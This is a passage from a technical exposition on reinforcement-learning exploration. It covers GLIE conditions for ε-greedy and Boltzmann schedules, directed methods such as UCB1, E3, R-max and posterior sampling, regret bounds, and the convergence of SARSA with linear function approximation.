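The textbook version of the first half requires independent draws. A learner's draws are not independent, because what it finds on one visit changes its estimates, which change the probabilities on the next. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version, in which each probability is conditional on everything that has happened so far.

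Their first schedule is ε-greedy with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{n(s)}, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

With $m$ actions, the agent takes any given action on its $n$th visit to a state with probability at least $c/(mn)$. Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... is infinite, the agent takes every action infinitely often in any state that it keeps visiting. In a communicating MDP it keeps visiting every state, by the argument about one-way doors. So n(s) grows without limit for every state, ε tends to zero, and the policy is GLIE. The upper limit on $c$ keeps ε below 1 on the first visit. Cesa-Bianchi uses $c = 1$, and a larger $c$ also works if the program caps ε at 1.

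The same sum decides the case for other schedules.

| ε on the nth visit to a state | Expected random draws in a million visits | Random draws never end | Greedy in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000 | yes | no |
| 1/√n | about 2,000 | yes | yes |
| 1/n | about 14 | yes | yes |
| 0.99 to the power n | 99 | no | yes |
| 1/n² | 1.6 | no | yes |
| 1 for the first 1,000 visits, then 0 | 1,000 | no | yes |

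The exponential schedule explores seven times as much as 1/n in the first million visits, but it fails because it does that exploring too early. After 2,000 visits, the chance that it ever makes another random draw is about one in five million, so an agent that still has a wrong estimate by then will almost certainly keep it. Between visit 2,000 and visit 1,000,000, the agent can expect only six more random draws under 1/n, compared with about 1,900 under 1/√n.

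### Boltzmann exploration

For Boltzmann exploration, it is easier to work with $\beta = 1/\tau$, the inverse of the temperature. The agent becomes greedy as $\beta$ grows to infinity, but $\beta$ must not grow too fast. Let $C(s)$ now stand for the difference between the highest and lowest estimates in state $s$. Each of the $m$ terms in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula is at most as large as the best action's, so every action has a probability of at least

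$$\frac{1}{m}\, e^{-\beta\, C(s)}$$

If the designer sets

$$\beta = \frac{\ln n(s)}{C(s)}$$

this becomes $1/(m\,n(s))$, and the sum is infinite as before. The estimates stay bounded when the rewards do, so $C(s)$ is bounded and $\beta$ goes to infinity. (When all the estimates are equal, the formula divides by zero, and the program should pick an action uniformly at random.)

With two actions, this schedule takes the worse-looking one with probability $1/(n+1)$ whatever the estimates are, so it is practically ε-greedy. With more actions, a single very bad one slows the shift toward the best-looking one. Suppose three actions have estimates of 10, 9 and 0. The spread is 10, so the second action's weight relative to the first is $n^{-0.1}$. After a million visits, the agent still takes the second action a fifth of the time, while it takes the third about once in a million.

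Szepesvari derives a version that depends only on known quantities. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, no two estimates can differ by more than $2R/(1-\gamma)$, so the designer can use that number in place of $C(s)$. The resulting schedule is GLIE, but its exploration can fade too slowly to be of much use. On the two arms that average 0.6 and 0.5, with $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $\beta$ is only 0.69 after a million pulls, and the agent still pulls the worse arm 48% of the time. That share would fall to 5% after about $10^{256}$ pulls. Szepesvari attributes the schedule to a worst-case analysis and reports that a real robot's learning converged without any Boltzmann exploration.

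### Schedules that stop exploring too soon

The opening claim about ε = 1/n² follows from a product. The agent explores on its first visit, and the chance that it never does so again is

$$\Big(1-\frac14\Big)\Big(1-\frac19\Big)\Big(1-\frac1{16}\Big)\cdots = \frac12$$

because the product up to the $N$th visit is $(N+1)/(2N)$. On the two arms, a random draw also has an even chance of landing on the arm that the agent already prefers. About 72% of runs therefore never test the other arm again after the first step.

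Published arguments often overlook how fast ε falls. *BlinkBud* (2025), which uses SARSA to control how often an earbud camera samples frames, infers infinite exploration from ε being above zero at every step, and greedy behaviour from ε tending to zero. Both conditions also hold for ε = 1/n², which falls too fast to guarantee infinite exploration, so whether the earbud's learner is GLIE depends on its schedule. Cesa-Bianchi also infers infinite exploration from a positive ε, but that conclusion is correct because the schedule in the proof is 1/n(s). Murphy requires only that ε vanish "gradually".

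Another error is to call a policy GLIE because it ends up greedy. *State-Separated SARSA* (2024) makes this error with a policy that explores uniformly for a set period and then always takes the action that looks best. Because it stops exploring, this policy fails the first condition, and the paper itself notes that it does not guarantee infinite updating. In the two-armed example, some runs stayed on the wrong arm permanently even after a hundred forced pulls.

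### Counting steps instead of visits

A schedule can also fail because it is based on the wrong count. For example, suppose a learner moves between two rooms. In the first, "stay" gives a reward of 1, while "cross" gives 0 and leads to the second room. In the second, "return" gives 0 and "press" gives 9 or −1 with equal probability, and both lead back to the first room. Alternating between "cross" and "press" averages a reward of 2 per step, twice as much as staying.

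If the first press pays −1, the agent comes to prefer "stay" and "return". From then on it presses only if it explores twice in a row. Suppose that ε = 1/t, where $t$ counts all the agent's steps. The chance that it crosses at step $t$ and presses at the next is

$$\frac{1}{2t} \times \frac{1}{2(t+1)}$$

and from step $T$ onward these chances add up to $1/(4T)$. If the agent is in the first room at step 1,000 with its wrong preferences, the chance that it ever presses again is at most 1 in 4,000. Yet it goes on crossing forever, since the sum of 1/(2t) is infinite. It visits the second room infinitely often and tries one of the two actions there only finitely often, which is exactly what the first GLIE condition forbids.

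Setting ε = 1/n(s), where n(s) counts the visits to state s, fixes this. The agent then presses on its $n$th visit to the second room with probability 1/(2n), however long ago the previous visit was, and these probabilities sum to infinity. But the fix works slowly. While its preferences stay the same, the agent enters the second room about seven times in a million steps and can expect to press once or twice.

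Chi's slides give ε = 1/k as an example of a GLIE schedule, with a single index $k$ for the whole policy. In the two rooms, this schedule is not GLIE if $k$ counts steps. Counting episodes causes the same problem. On the cliff grid with ε = 1/n in the $n$th episode, an agent that has settled on the edge route reaches the top row only if it strays upward twice in one episode. The probabilities of this happening have a finite sum over all episodes, so the agent eventually stops visiting the top row. This does no harm here because the best route runs along the edge, but a designer who needs a learner would not know that in advance.

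A single clock can still work if exploration fades more slowly. If the agent must explore $k$ times in a row to reach some action, a rate of $t^{-1/k}$ is slow enough, since its $k$th power is 1/t. For $k = 10$, ε is still 0.25 after a million steps. A rate of 1/ln t works for any $k$, and is still 0.07 after a million steps and 0.05 after a billion. *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes* (2019) takes this approach with Boltzmann exploration. Its $\beta$ depends only on the episode number, and the derivation limits its growth so that the agent still visits every state and action in infinitely many episodes.

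Step sizes have the same weakness. B(E)4M36SMU recommends a separate ε for each state and a separate step size for each state and action as the more practical choice. For step sizes, this choice can also determine whether the learner converges. Suppose an ε = 1/t learner on the two arms also uses a step size of 1/t, with t counting all pulls. At step t, it pulls the arm with the lower estimate with probability 1/(2t), and then moves that estimate by a fraction 1/t of the way to the new reward. From step 1,000 onward, these fractions add up to only 1/2,000 on average, so the estimate hardly moves even though the learner pulls the arm infinitely often.

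### What fading costs when the environment changes

The two-armed learner with ε = 1/t was already slow to notice that a rejected arm had improved, and more actions make the wait much longer. With ε = 1/n and $m$ actions, the chance that the agent never picks a given action at random between visit $n$ and visit $kn$ is about $k^{-1/m}$. With ten actions, there is an even chance that it won't do so before visit $1{,}024\,n$. If a rejected action becomes the best one after 1,000 visits, the agent may well not try it at random until around visit 1,000,000. With ε = $1/\sqrt n$, the typical wait at that point is only about 230 visits, with the agent exploring on about 3% of them.

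A drop in the preferred action's rewards is easier to detect. The agent takes that action nearly every time, so it receives the lower rewards right away.

A designer who expects the environment to change can keep exploration constant and accept a lower standard than long-run optimality, or restart the counts after each known change. Per-state counts let the designer restart exploration only where the change happened, but the step sizes must also restart for the states that lead there, since their values depend on what comes later. Restarts have to become rarer over time, or the agent won't become greedy in the limit.

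### Checking a schedule

| What to check | Symptom if it fails |
|---|---|
| For each action in each state, the chances of taking it add up to infinity over the visits to that state | Some actions' counts stop growing, and repeated runs settle on different policies |
| ε depends on visits to the state, or fades slowly enough on a single clock | Counts keep growing near the agent's usual route and stop growing a few exploratory moves away from it |
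| ε tends to zero, with no fixed minimum | Reward levels off and jumps when the user switches exploration off; SARSA may keep a detour |
| With Boltzmann exploration, β goes to infinity but no faster than ln n(s)/C(s) | Too fast: the agent stops trying actions. Too slow: it keeps choosing almost at random among actions with similar estimates |
| The step sizes for each state and action add up to infinity | Estimates stop moving while new rewards still disagree with them |
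| The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum | Estimates keep fluctuating, and close decisions keep flipping |
| The agent can get from every state to every other | It stops visiting some states, and their estimates stay wrong |

The symptoms can reveal a fault, but their absence doesn't prove that a schedule meets the GLIE conditions, because both conditions concern the limit. In a log of a million visits, the exponential schedule from the earlier table would look more thorough than 1/n. The designer has to check the sums from the formulas and use the logs to see whether the program applies those formulas. Even a schedule that passes every check may explore far too little in the time available.

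## Checking the time it takes: random and directed exploration

A schedule can satisfy both GLIE conditions and still need more episodes than any agent will complete. In the safe-or-edge example, "safe" gives a reward of 8, and "edge" leads to a second state where "on" gives 10 and "off" gives −100. Suppose the agent prefers "safe" from the start and uses ε = 0.5/n(s). It then chooses "edge" in the $n$th episode with probability 0.25/n, so in $N$ episodes it reaches the second state about $0.25 \ln N$ times. That is three or four visits in a million episodes and about five in a billion.

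### Episodes until the agent changes its mind

The number of visits the agent needs depends on the update rule and the step size. Suppose Q-learning uses running averages, all estimates for "edge" and the second state start at zero, and the agent chooses "on" at its first visit. The first target for "edge" is 0, because the program computes it on arrival, before the agent has tried anything in the second state. Every later target is 10. After $n$ visits the estimate is $10(n-1)/n$, which first exceeds 8 at the sixth visit. The expected number of visits reaches six after about $10^{10}$ episodes.

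Expected SARSA has a further obstacle, because "edge" is the better choice for an exploring agent only when ε in the second state is below 2/55, or about 0.036. Even if the agent already knows what "on" and "off" pay, its target on the $n$th visit is

$$10 - 55 \times \frac{0.5}{n} = 10 - \frac{27.5}{n}$$

which exceeds 8 only from the 14th visit. With a step size of 1, the agent changes its preference at that visit, after about $10^{24}$ episodes. A running average also has to outweigh the low early targets, and this takes 66 visits.

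| Update rule and step size on the nth visit | Visits, ε = 0.5/n(s) | Episodes | Visits, ε = 0.5/√n(s) | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 1/n | 6 | about 10^10 | 6 | about 160 |
| Q-learning, 3/(n+2) | 3 | about 90,000 | 3 | about 45 |
| Expected SARSA, 1 | 14 | about 10^24 | 190 | about 145,000 |
| Expected SARSA, 1/n | 66 | about 10^114 | 716 | about 2 million |

A simulator running a million episodes a second would complete $10^{10}$ episodes in a few hours but would need more than 30 billion years to complete $10^{24}$. Under the slower schedule, ε in the second state takes longer to fall, so Expected SARSA needs many more visits, but it makes them far sooner.

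Each episode count is the point at which the expected number of visits reaches the required number, but single runs vary enormously. With ε = 0.5/n(s), the sixth visit comes after about $10^5$ to $10^{16}$ episodes in four out of five runs. In about half of all runs, ordinary SARSA's first six visits include no "off", so its targets match Q-learning's and it changes its preference just as early, although a later "off" can reverse the change.

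### A chain of unfavoured actions

The agent in this example needs only one exploratory action to reach the informative state. Another example has ten states in a row, where "forward" leads to the next state and "back" returns the agent to the first. Going back gives a reward of 0.01. Going forward from the tenth state gives a reward of 10 and also returns the agent to the first. If an agent has only collected the small reward, its greedy action is "back" in every state. With ε fixed at 0.1, it takes "forward" with probability 0.05 in each state, so it reaches the large reward with probability $0.05^{10}$, or about once in $10^{13}$ attempts.

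Langford calls such problems key-lock MDPs and states that in some MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions, random exploration around a greedy policy needs a number of explorations that grows as $A^S$. The small reward for going back makes the problem harder, but even without it, an agent that broke ties at random would need about 1,000 attempts for ten states and a billion for thirty. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives an example of this kind for Q-learning with estimates that start at zero.

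Fading exploration makes the chain much harder. Even with only three states and ε = 1/n(s), which is a GLIE schedule, the agent needs about four visits to the third state before it can expect one random step forward there. To make those four visits, it needs about 1,700 visits to the second state, and reaching the second state that often requires a number of first-state visits with more than 1,400 digits. The agent will still find the reward eventually, with probability 1.

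A designer can estimate this time beforehand. If the agent must take $k$ unfavoured actions in a row, has $m$ actions to choose from and explores at rate ε, it needs about $(m/\varepsilon)^k$ attempts. Raising ε helps, but even an agent that acts at random needs about $m^k$ attempts. To avoid exponential growth in $k$, the agent has to deliberately seek out what it has not yet tried.

### Confidence bounds in bandits

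Directed exploration uses a record of what the agent doesn't know. In a bandit, the simplest such record is how often the agent has pulled each arm. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest total. The standard version, UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer published in 2002, gives an arm with $n$ pulls by step $t$ the score

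$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}}$$

Pulling an arm shrinks its bonus, and leaving it alone lets the bonus grow slowly. The learner therefore always returns to an arm whose rewards have been low by chance, but pulls a clearly worse arm less and less often. If an arm's true average is lower than the best arm's by $\Delta$, the learner chooses it only while its bonus is about $\Delta$ or more, which limits it to about $2\ln t/\Delta^2$ pulls. Expected regret is guaranteed to stay below $8 \ln T/\Delta$ for each inferior arm, plus a constant, as long as rewards are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have averages that do not change.

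No learner can improve on logarithmic growth across the board. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on all bandits of a given kind, then on each of them its regret must eventually grow at least as fast as

$$\ln T \sum_i \frac{\Delta_i}{d(p_i,p^*)}, \qquad d(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here each arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, $p^*$ is the best arm's average reward, and the sum covers the inferior arms. $d$ measures how hard it is to mistake one average for the other. For averages of 0.5 and 0.6, $d$ is about 0.02, so the limit is about $4.9 \ln T$. The limit exists for the same reason that sublinear regret conflicts with a PAC bound, which is that the learner must keep checking that the worse-looking arm has not merely been unlucky.

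For the two arms from the earlier sections, we can estimate UCB1's regret by ignoring chance fluctuations and finding where the two arms' scores are equal. This gives a regret of about 90 after 10,000 steps and 250 after a million. Constant ε = 0.1 had a regret of about 70 and 5,000 at the same points. UCB1's logarithmic guarantee therefore gives it no advantage over the first 10,000 steps, when its bonuses still make it pull the inferior arm nearly 900 times.

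### Treating the unknown as good

In an MDP, a bonus for the immediate action is not enough, because the action worth exploring may be ten states away and the agent has to plan a route to it. E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), which Kearns and Singh published in 1998, was the first algorithm shown to do this in polynomial time.

1. The agent counts its tries of each action in each state, and a state becomes "known" once every count there is high enough.
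2. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least.
3. In a known state, it computes from its data a plan that earns as much as possible without leaving the known states. If that plan is good enough, it follows it.
4. Otherwise it computes a plan for reaching an unknown state and follows that.

The fourth step works because, if no plan within the known states is nearly optimal, the optimal policy must leave those states reasonably often, so a plan for leaving them exists. According to Langford, E3 finds a nearly optimal policy with probability $1-\delta$ after a number of explorations that grows as $S^2A$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the accuracy and the time horizon.

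R-max, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, replaces the two plans with one. The agent assumes that every action it has not tried often enough leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever. It computes the best policy for this imaginary MDP and follows it. Once it has tried an action often enough, it replaces the assumption about that action with the observed rewards and transitions and plans again. Either the policy collects about as much reward as the agent calculated, in which case it is nearly optimal, or the agent soon reaches an insufficiently tried action and learns something. The second case can happen only a limited number of times, so R-max is PAC-MDP.

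The ten-state chain is deterministic, so R-max needs to try each action only once in each state. If it always tries "back" first, it does so in the first state on the first attempt. On the second, it goes forward once and tries "back" in the second state, and so on. It has tried "back" in all ten states after 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 steps and reaches the reward ten steps later, whereas ε-greedy exploration needed $10^{13}$ attempts.

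Both algorithms need bounded rewards and a finite MDP small enough for the program to store and solve repeatedly. For R-max, the designer must also supply a reward maximum and the required number of tries. If the maximum is too low, the agent may not find unknown actions attractive enough to try, and if the required number is too small, unlucky results can mislead it permanently. With a fixed number of tries, R-max is also a PAC algorithm that stops learning at the chosen accuracy.

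Polynomial time can still be long. *EUBRL* (2025) quotes the best possible rates for discounted MDPs. In the worst case, the number of steps that fall short of optimal by more than $\eta$ is at least of order

$$\frac{SA}{\eta^2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

With ten states, two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the fraction is already two million. The chain is much easier than this because its transitions and rewards are fixed.

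### Optimistic Q-learning

Q-learning can explore in a directed way without a model of the environment, and in the safe-or-edge example it needs only optimistic starting values to do so. Every estimate starts at 11, just above the highest possible return, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. It tries "safe" and learns that its reward is 8. It then goes to the edge, where it may try "off" once before it tries "on". After three episodes it takes "edge" and "on" every time, and it has lost at most 112 compared with the optimal policy. A Q-learning agent with ε = 0.5/n(s) loses about 2 in each of its first $10^{10}$ episodes.

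When rewards are random, a few bad results can use up the initial optimism, so the program must keep adding to it. Q-learning with UCB-Hoeffding bonuses, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* describes, does this for episodes of fixed length $H$. All estimates start at the highest possible return. On the $t$th try of an action in a state, the program adds to the usual target the bonus

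$$b_t = c\,\sqrt{\frac{H^3 \ln(SAT/\delta)}{t}}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps. The agent always acts greedily. With high probability the estimates stay above $Q^*$, so an action that looks best either is nearly best or has an inflated estimate, which further tries bring down. Because the bonus enters the target, it also spreads backwards to earlier states and draws the agent toward distant unknown actions.

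The step size has to be about $H/t$ instead of $1/t$. A step size of $1/t$ gives a running average, which weights early targets as much as later ones, even though the early ones come from poor estimates of the next state. In the small example in the table above, $H = 2$, so the usual choice $(H+1)/(H+t)$ is the step size $3/(n+2)$. It halved the visits Q-learning needed and cut the time from $10^{10}$ episodes to 90,000.

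With probability $1-\delta$, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{H^4SAT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a version with more precise bonuses improves $H^4$ to $H^3$. The guarantee assumes a table of values, bounded rewards and a fixed episode length. Delayed Q-learning, an older algorithm that is also model-free, needs on the order of $SA$ explorations. Langford points out that no algorithm can improve on this dependence on $S$ and $A$, though E3 depends less heavily on the accuracy and the horizon.

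### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling, the form of Thompson sampling used for MDPs, starts from a prior distribution over possible MDPs. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one MDP from the current distribution, computes that MDP's optimal policy and follows it until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it observed.

Suppose the agent knows that the chain has ten states with a reward at the end, but doesn't know which of two actions leads forward in each state. It draws a guess for every state and follows those guesses. A wrong guess sends it back to the start and reveals the right action for that state. On average, five of the ten guesses are wrong, so the agent reaches the reward on about its sixth attempt. The agent must keep the same guesses for the whole episode, because if it redraws them at every step, it may set out for the end of the chain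 and turn back halfway.

Osband, Russo and Van Roy proved in 2013 that the expected regret of posterior sampling is at most of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The expectation is over MDPs drawn from the agent's prior, so the result guarantees nothing if the prior gives the true MDP no probability. Much of the method's speed in the chain came from a prior that already described the problem well. The agent must also be able to sample from the posterior and solve the MDP it draws.

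### What random exploration guarantees in finite time

Until recently, nobody had proved a regret bound for ordinary Q-learning in discounted MDPs. In October 2025, Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with plain ε-greedy exploration, and they analysed a smoothed version. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) study the smoothed version, replacing the greedy choice with a Boltzmann choice at a falling temperature. They prove that its regret is at most about $N^{9/10}$ after $N$ steps, whereas methods based on optimism achieve $\sqrt{N}$. For a million steps, these expressions are about 250,000 and 1,000, but they are upper limits that leave out constants, and real losses may be much smaller.

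This bound uses a schedule in which ε falls roughly as $n^{-0.1}$, far more slowly than 1/n, so after a million steps the agent still explores about a quarter of the time. The result also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other under every policy it might follow.

For Boltzmann exploration alone, one term in the bound has an exponent that depends on the smallest difference in value between a best action and a worse one. On the two arms, with $\gamma = 0.9$, that exponent is at least 0.999. The term grows almost linearly because the temperature must fall slowly enough to keep the agent exploring. Singh, Chandak and colleagues leave open whether ε-greedy Q-learning could reach $N^{2/3}$, the rate for ε-greedy exploration in bandits.

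### When simple exploration is enough

Some problems can be solved much faster than these worst cases. Consider a game of 20 moves with two choices at each move. Each right choice earns a reward of 1, and after a wrong choice the agent gets no more reward. The game has about a million different positions. One guarantee for R-max grows with the number of states, the number of actions and the episode length, and for this game it allows about 40 million steps. But an agent can find the best sequence in 40 episodes by working through the moves in order. For each move, it tries each choice in one episode, plays the remaining moves at random, and keeps the choice that earned the reward.

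Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, measure how easily random exploration can improve a given policy. In a finite MDP, take the agent's current greedy policy and some better policy. Let $c$ be the smallest number for which the exploring agent takes every action in every state, at each step of the episode, at least $1/c$ times as often as either policy does. The myopic exploration gap is

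$$\alpha = \max \frac{\text{improvement in value}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

over all better policies. The number of episodes the agent spends on bad policies is at most proportional to $1/\alpha^2$, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that this dependence is unavoidable. The better policy need not be optimal. It is enough that the agent can always find some improvement close to what it already does.

Their example is a grid on which the agent must walk 13 steps to a goal without a detour. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and a single reward at the goal, $1/\alpha^2$ is about $3 \times 10^{21}$. A small reward on every second square of the shortest path reduces it to about a million, since the agent never needs more than two lucky steps to reach the next reward. Small rewards that lead into a corner instead don't help, because $1/\alpha^2$ is again about $3 \times 10^{21}$ for an agent that has learned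 to collect them all.

If actions do not affect the next state, as when a website picks an advertisement for each new visitor, ε-greedy exploration has regret of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes. In the worst case, regret for episodes of length $H$ is of order $T^{(H+1)/(H+2)}$. With $H = 10$, the average loss per episode falls as $T^{-1/12}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a trillion times as many episodes. In these results, the designer sets ε based on the planned number of episodes and keeps it constant during the run.

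Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, object that the 2022 bounds are impractical and often vacuous. To compare theory with practice, they worked out every state and transition in 155 deterministic MDPs from Atari games and other common benchmarks, with up to tens of millions of states. They then ran PPO and DQN, two standard neural-network algorithms that explore at random. In 104 of the MDPs, an agent could act optimally by choosing, at each step, the action that would have the highest value if it acted completely at random afterwards. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 77% of these MDPs, but in only 29% of the others.

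Their measure, the effective horizon, generalizes this property. It is defined using an agent that tries all sequences of $k$ actions and judges each by the average result of $m$ random continuations. The effective horizon is the smallest value of $k + \log_A m$ at which this agent finds an optimal policy at least half the time. The number of steps the agent needs grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than with the episode length. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, although the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$.

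Across the benchmark, bounds based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the time PPO needed, compared with 0.26 for a bound based on directed exploration. In the safe-or-edge example, "edge" is worth −45 to an agent that continues at random, so choosing correctly requires looking two actions ahead instead of one. A practical drawback of the measure is that computing it requires the full table of states and transitions. It also doesn't account for how a neural network generalizes from one state to similar ones. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to random transitions.

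Sometimes the agent learns about actions without taking them. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study problems in which the only unknown is a random process that the agent cannot influence. For example, once a shop has seen the day's demand, it can calculate what any other stock order would have earned. A purely greedy learner's regret then grows as the square root of the number of episodes, however many stock levels and order sizes there are. This requires the shop to observe the full demand, including that of customers who left with nothing. Liang and colleagues also show that a purely greedy learner can have linear regret if the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown.

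Natural variety can serve the same purpose. Slivkins and colleagues find that in linear contextual bandits, where the agent sees a description of each new situation and rewards depend on it linearly, greedy choice succeeds if the situations are diverse enough but may fail otherwise. A penalty for departing from a random reference policy also creates variety. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that a strong penalty keeps the agent's choices random enough to need no exploration bonus, but as the penalty weakens, added exploration gives a better guarantee.

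A short horizon also favours simple methods. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that a learner can do better by accepting a small chance of settling on the wrong arm than by checking for ever. Its learner is the greedy one with imaginary starting payoffs. With ten payoffs of 1 for each arm in the running example, the learner abandons the better arm for good in 1.7% of runs. Over 10,000 steps it loses about 17 on average this way, and early pulls of the inferior arm bring the total loss to roughly 25, compared with 90 for UCB1. Over a million steps the same learner loses more than 1,700, so the number of imaginary payoffs has to grow with the horizon. Zhou and colleagues give rules for setting this number, including one that needs neither the horizon nor the arms' averages. They report that their learners matched or beat Thompson sampling and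 other leading methods in simulations.

Another reason to explore simply is that it takes less computation. The directed methods described here keep a count or a belief for every action in every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to list. Dann, Mansour and colleagues report that the known methods with worst-case guarantees for such problems require either difficult optimization or sampling from complicated distributions. ε-greedy learning requires only fitting value estimates to data by least squares, which is feasible even with large neural networks.

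## Carrying the method over to neural networks and language models

The convergence theorems for Q-learning and SARSA assume that the program stores a separate estimate for every action in every state. A program that steers by camera images or writes text meets too many states for that, so it computes its estimates from a formula with adjustable weights, such as a neural network. Two assumptions of the theorems then fail.

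The method assumes that states recur. A language model that picks each word piece from a list of 100,000 can write $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 pieces, so it will hardly ever face the same half-written text twice. The GLIE conditions require infinite exploration only in states that the agent visits infinitely often, and here there may be none. The schedule ε = 1/n(s) also fails, because if every state is new, n(s) is always 1 and the agent explores at every step. The designer has to go back to a schedule that lowers ε over time for all states together.

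The other is that an update changes one estimate and leaves the rest alone. The simplest approximation is linear:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s,a)$$

The features $\phi_i$ are numbers that describe the state and action, and the agent learns the weights $w_i$. Each update moves the weights in proportion to the features:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \phi(s,a)\,\big[\text{target} - Q(s,a)\big]$$

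If every state-action pair has its own feature, this rule is the same as the table rule. With fewer features, each update also changes the estimates for other states that share those features. This lets the agent act sensibly in states it has never seen, but an update that improves the estimate for one state can make the estimate for another worse.

### A preference that undoes itself

Suppose harvesting a field gives a reward of 1 if the agent rested the field on the previous step and 0 if it harvested the field. Resting always gives 0.5. The agent considers only immediate rewards (γ = 0). If it keeps its value estimates in a table, it learns to harvest a rested field and rest a harvested one, for an average reward of 0.75 per step.

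Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has one weight for each action and no feature for the condition of the field. If it prefers harvesting, it harvests 95% of the time, so only 5% of its harvests follow a rest, and harvesting pays 0.05 on average. Resting then looks better, so the preference changes. Once the agent prefers resting, 95% of its harvests follow a rest and pay 0.95 on average, so harvesting looks better and the preference switches back. With shrinking step sizes, the estimate for harvesting approaches 0.5, but the preferred action still keeps changing.

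The literature calls such behaviour chattering. Gordon (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, proved that the weights in SARSA with linear approximation end up in a bounded region with probability 1, even if they never settle. The proof assumes a finite MDP and an agent that changes its policy only between episodes. A finite MDP has only finitely many ε-greedy policies for a given ε. While the agent follows one of them, the updates pull the weights toward a point determined by that policy, as the harvest estimate is pulled toward 0.05 or 0.95 above. Changing the policy moves this point, but all the points lie within a finite distance of one another, so weights that stray far from them are pulled back under any of the policies.

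Q-learning lacks this protection, and its weights can grow without limit. Its target uses the best next action, while the data come from the actions the agent takes, so the updates don't necessarily move the weights toward a fixed point.

Gordon calls the bound too loose to give much reason to believe the estimates are useful. The bound does rule out weights growing without limit, which would be the easiest failure to notice. A designer who sees stable weights therefore knows little about whether the policy is good.

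### What a smooth policy buys

The field agent chatters because, at a tie, even a tiny change in an estimate can move its probability of harvesting from 0.05 to 0.95. Boltzmann exploration makes this change gradual. A policy is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes no action's probability by more than $Kd$. An ε-greedy policy has no such constant because its probabilities jump at ties. For Boltzmann exploration, $K$ is proportional to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, so a higher temperature gives a smoother policy.

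To see what smoothness does, suppose that the field agent holds its policy until its estimates have settled and only then revises it. If it harvests with probability $p$, harvesting pays $1-p$ on average, and the next policy harvests with probability

$$p_{\text{next}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.5-p)/\tau}}$$

When $p$ moves slightly away from 0.5, the next policy moves $1/(4\tau)$ times as far in the opposite direction. Above $\tau = 0.25$, these swings die out and the agent settles into harvesting half the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, they grow until the agent alternates between harvesting 99% and 1% of the time.

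Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyze ordinary SARSA, which may change its policy at every step. If $K$ is small enough and every action keeps a fixed minimum probability, the weights converge to a single point with probability 1. In a later correction, they restricted the SARSA theorem to finite state spaces; the original version also allowed continuous ones.

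*Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zou, Xu and Liang, 2019) bounds how fast the weights converge. After $T$ steps, the mean squared distance between the weights and their limit is at most of order $\log^3 T / T$, so halving the typical error takes somewhat more than four times as many steps. The proof is difficult because the policy changes at every step, and the distribution of the data changes with it. Zou and colleagues therefore compare the real agent with an imaginary one whose policy was frozen a little earlier. The two stay close because the policy changes smoothly with the weights and the step sizes are small, and known results apply to the frozen one. The paper takes the limit point from the original 2008 theorem and works with a continuous state space, which the corrected theorem no longer covers.

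| Result for linear SARSA | When the policy may change | Where the weights go | Smoothness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | between episodes | a bounded region | none |
| Melo and colleagues | every step | a single point | $K$ small enough |
| Zou and colleagues | every step | a single point, at a known rate | $K$ small enough |
| Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022) | every step | a bounded region, at a known rate | any finite $K$ |

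*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* studies a version of SARSA that keeps the weights inside a ball of fixed radius. It proves that the weights converge to a region, which is much smaller than the ball if the rewards are not too large.

### Why smoothness pulls against becoming greedy

An agent exploits what it has learned by letting small differences between estimates decide its actions, and a small $K$ prevents this. Zhang and colleagues calculate how restrictive this is for Boltzmann exploration with bounded weights. If two estimates can differ by at most 1 and the temperature has to be 10, the agent can take the better action at most 52% of the time. They note that most successful applications of SARSA use ε-greedy policies or low temperatures, so the theorems that guarantee a single limit do not apply to them. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA*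 (2025), which analyzes several agents training a shared set of weights, shows the extreme case of this conflict. When the smoothness constant is zero, the method only evaluates a fixed policy and never improves it.

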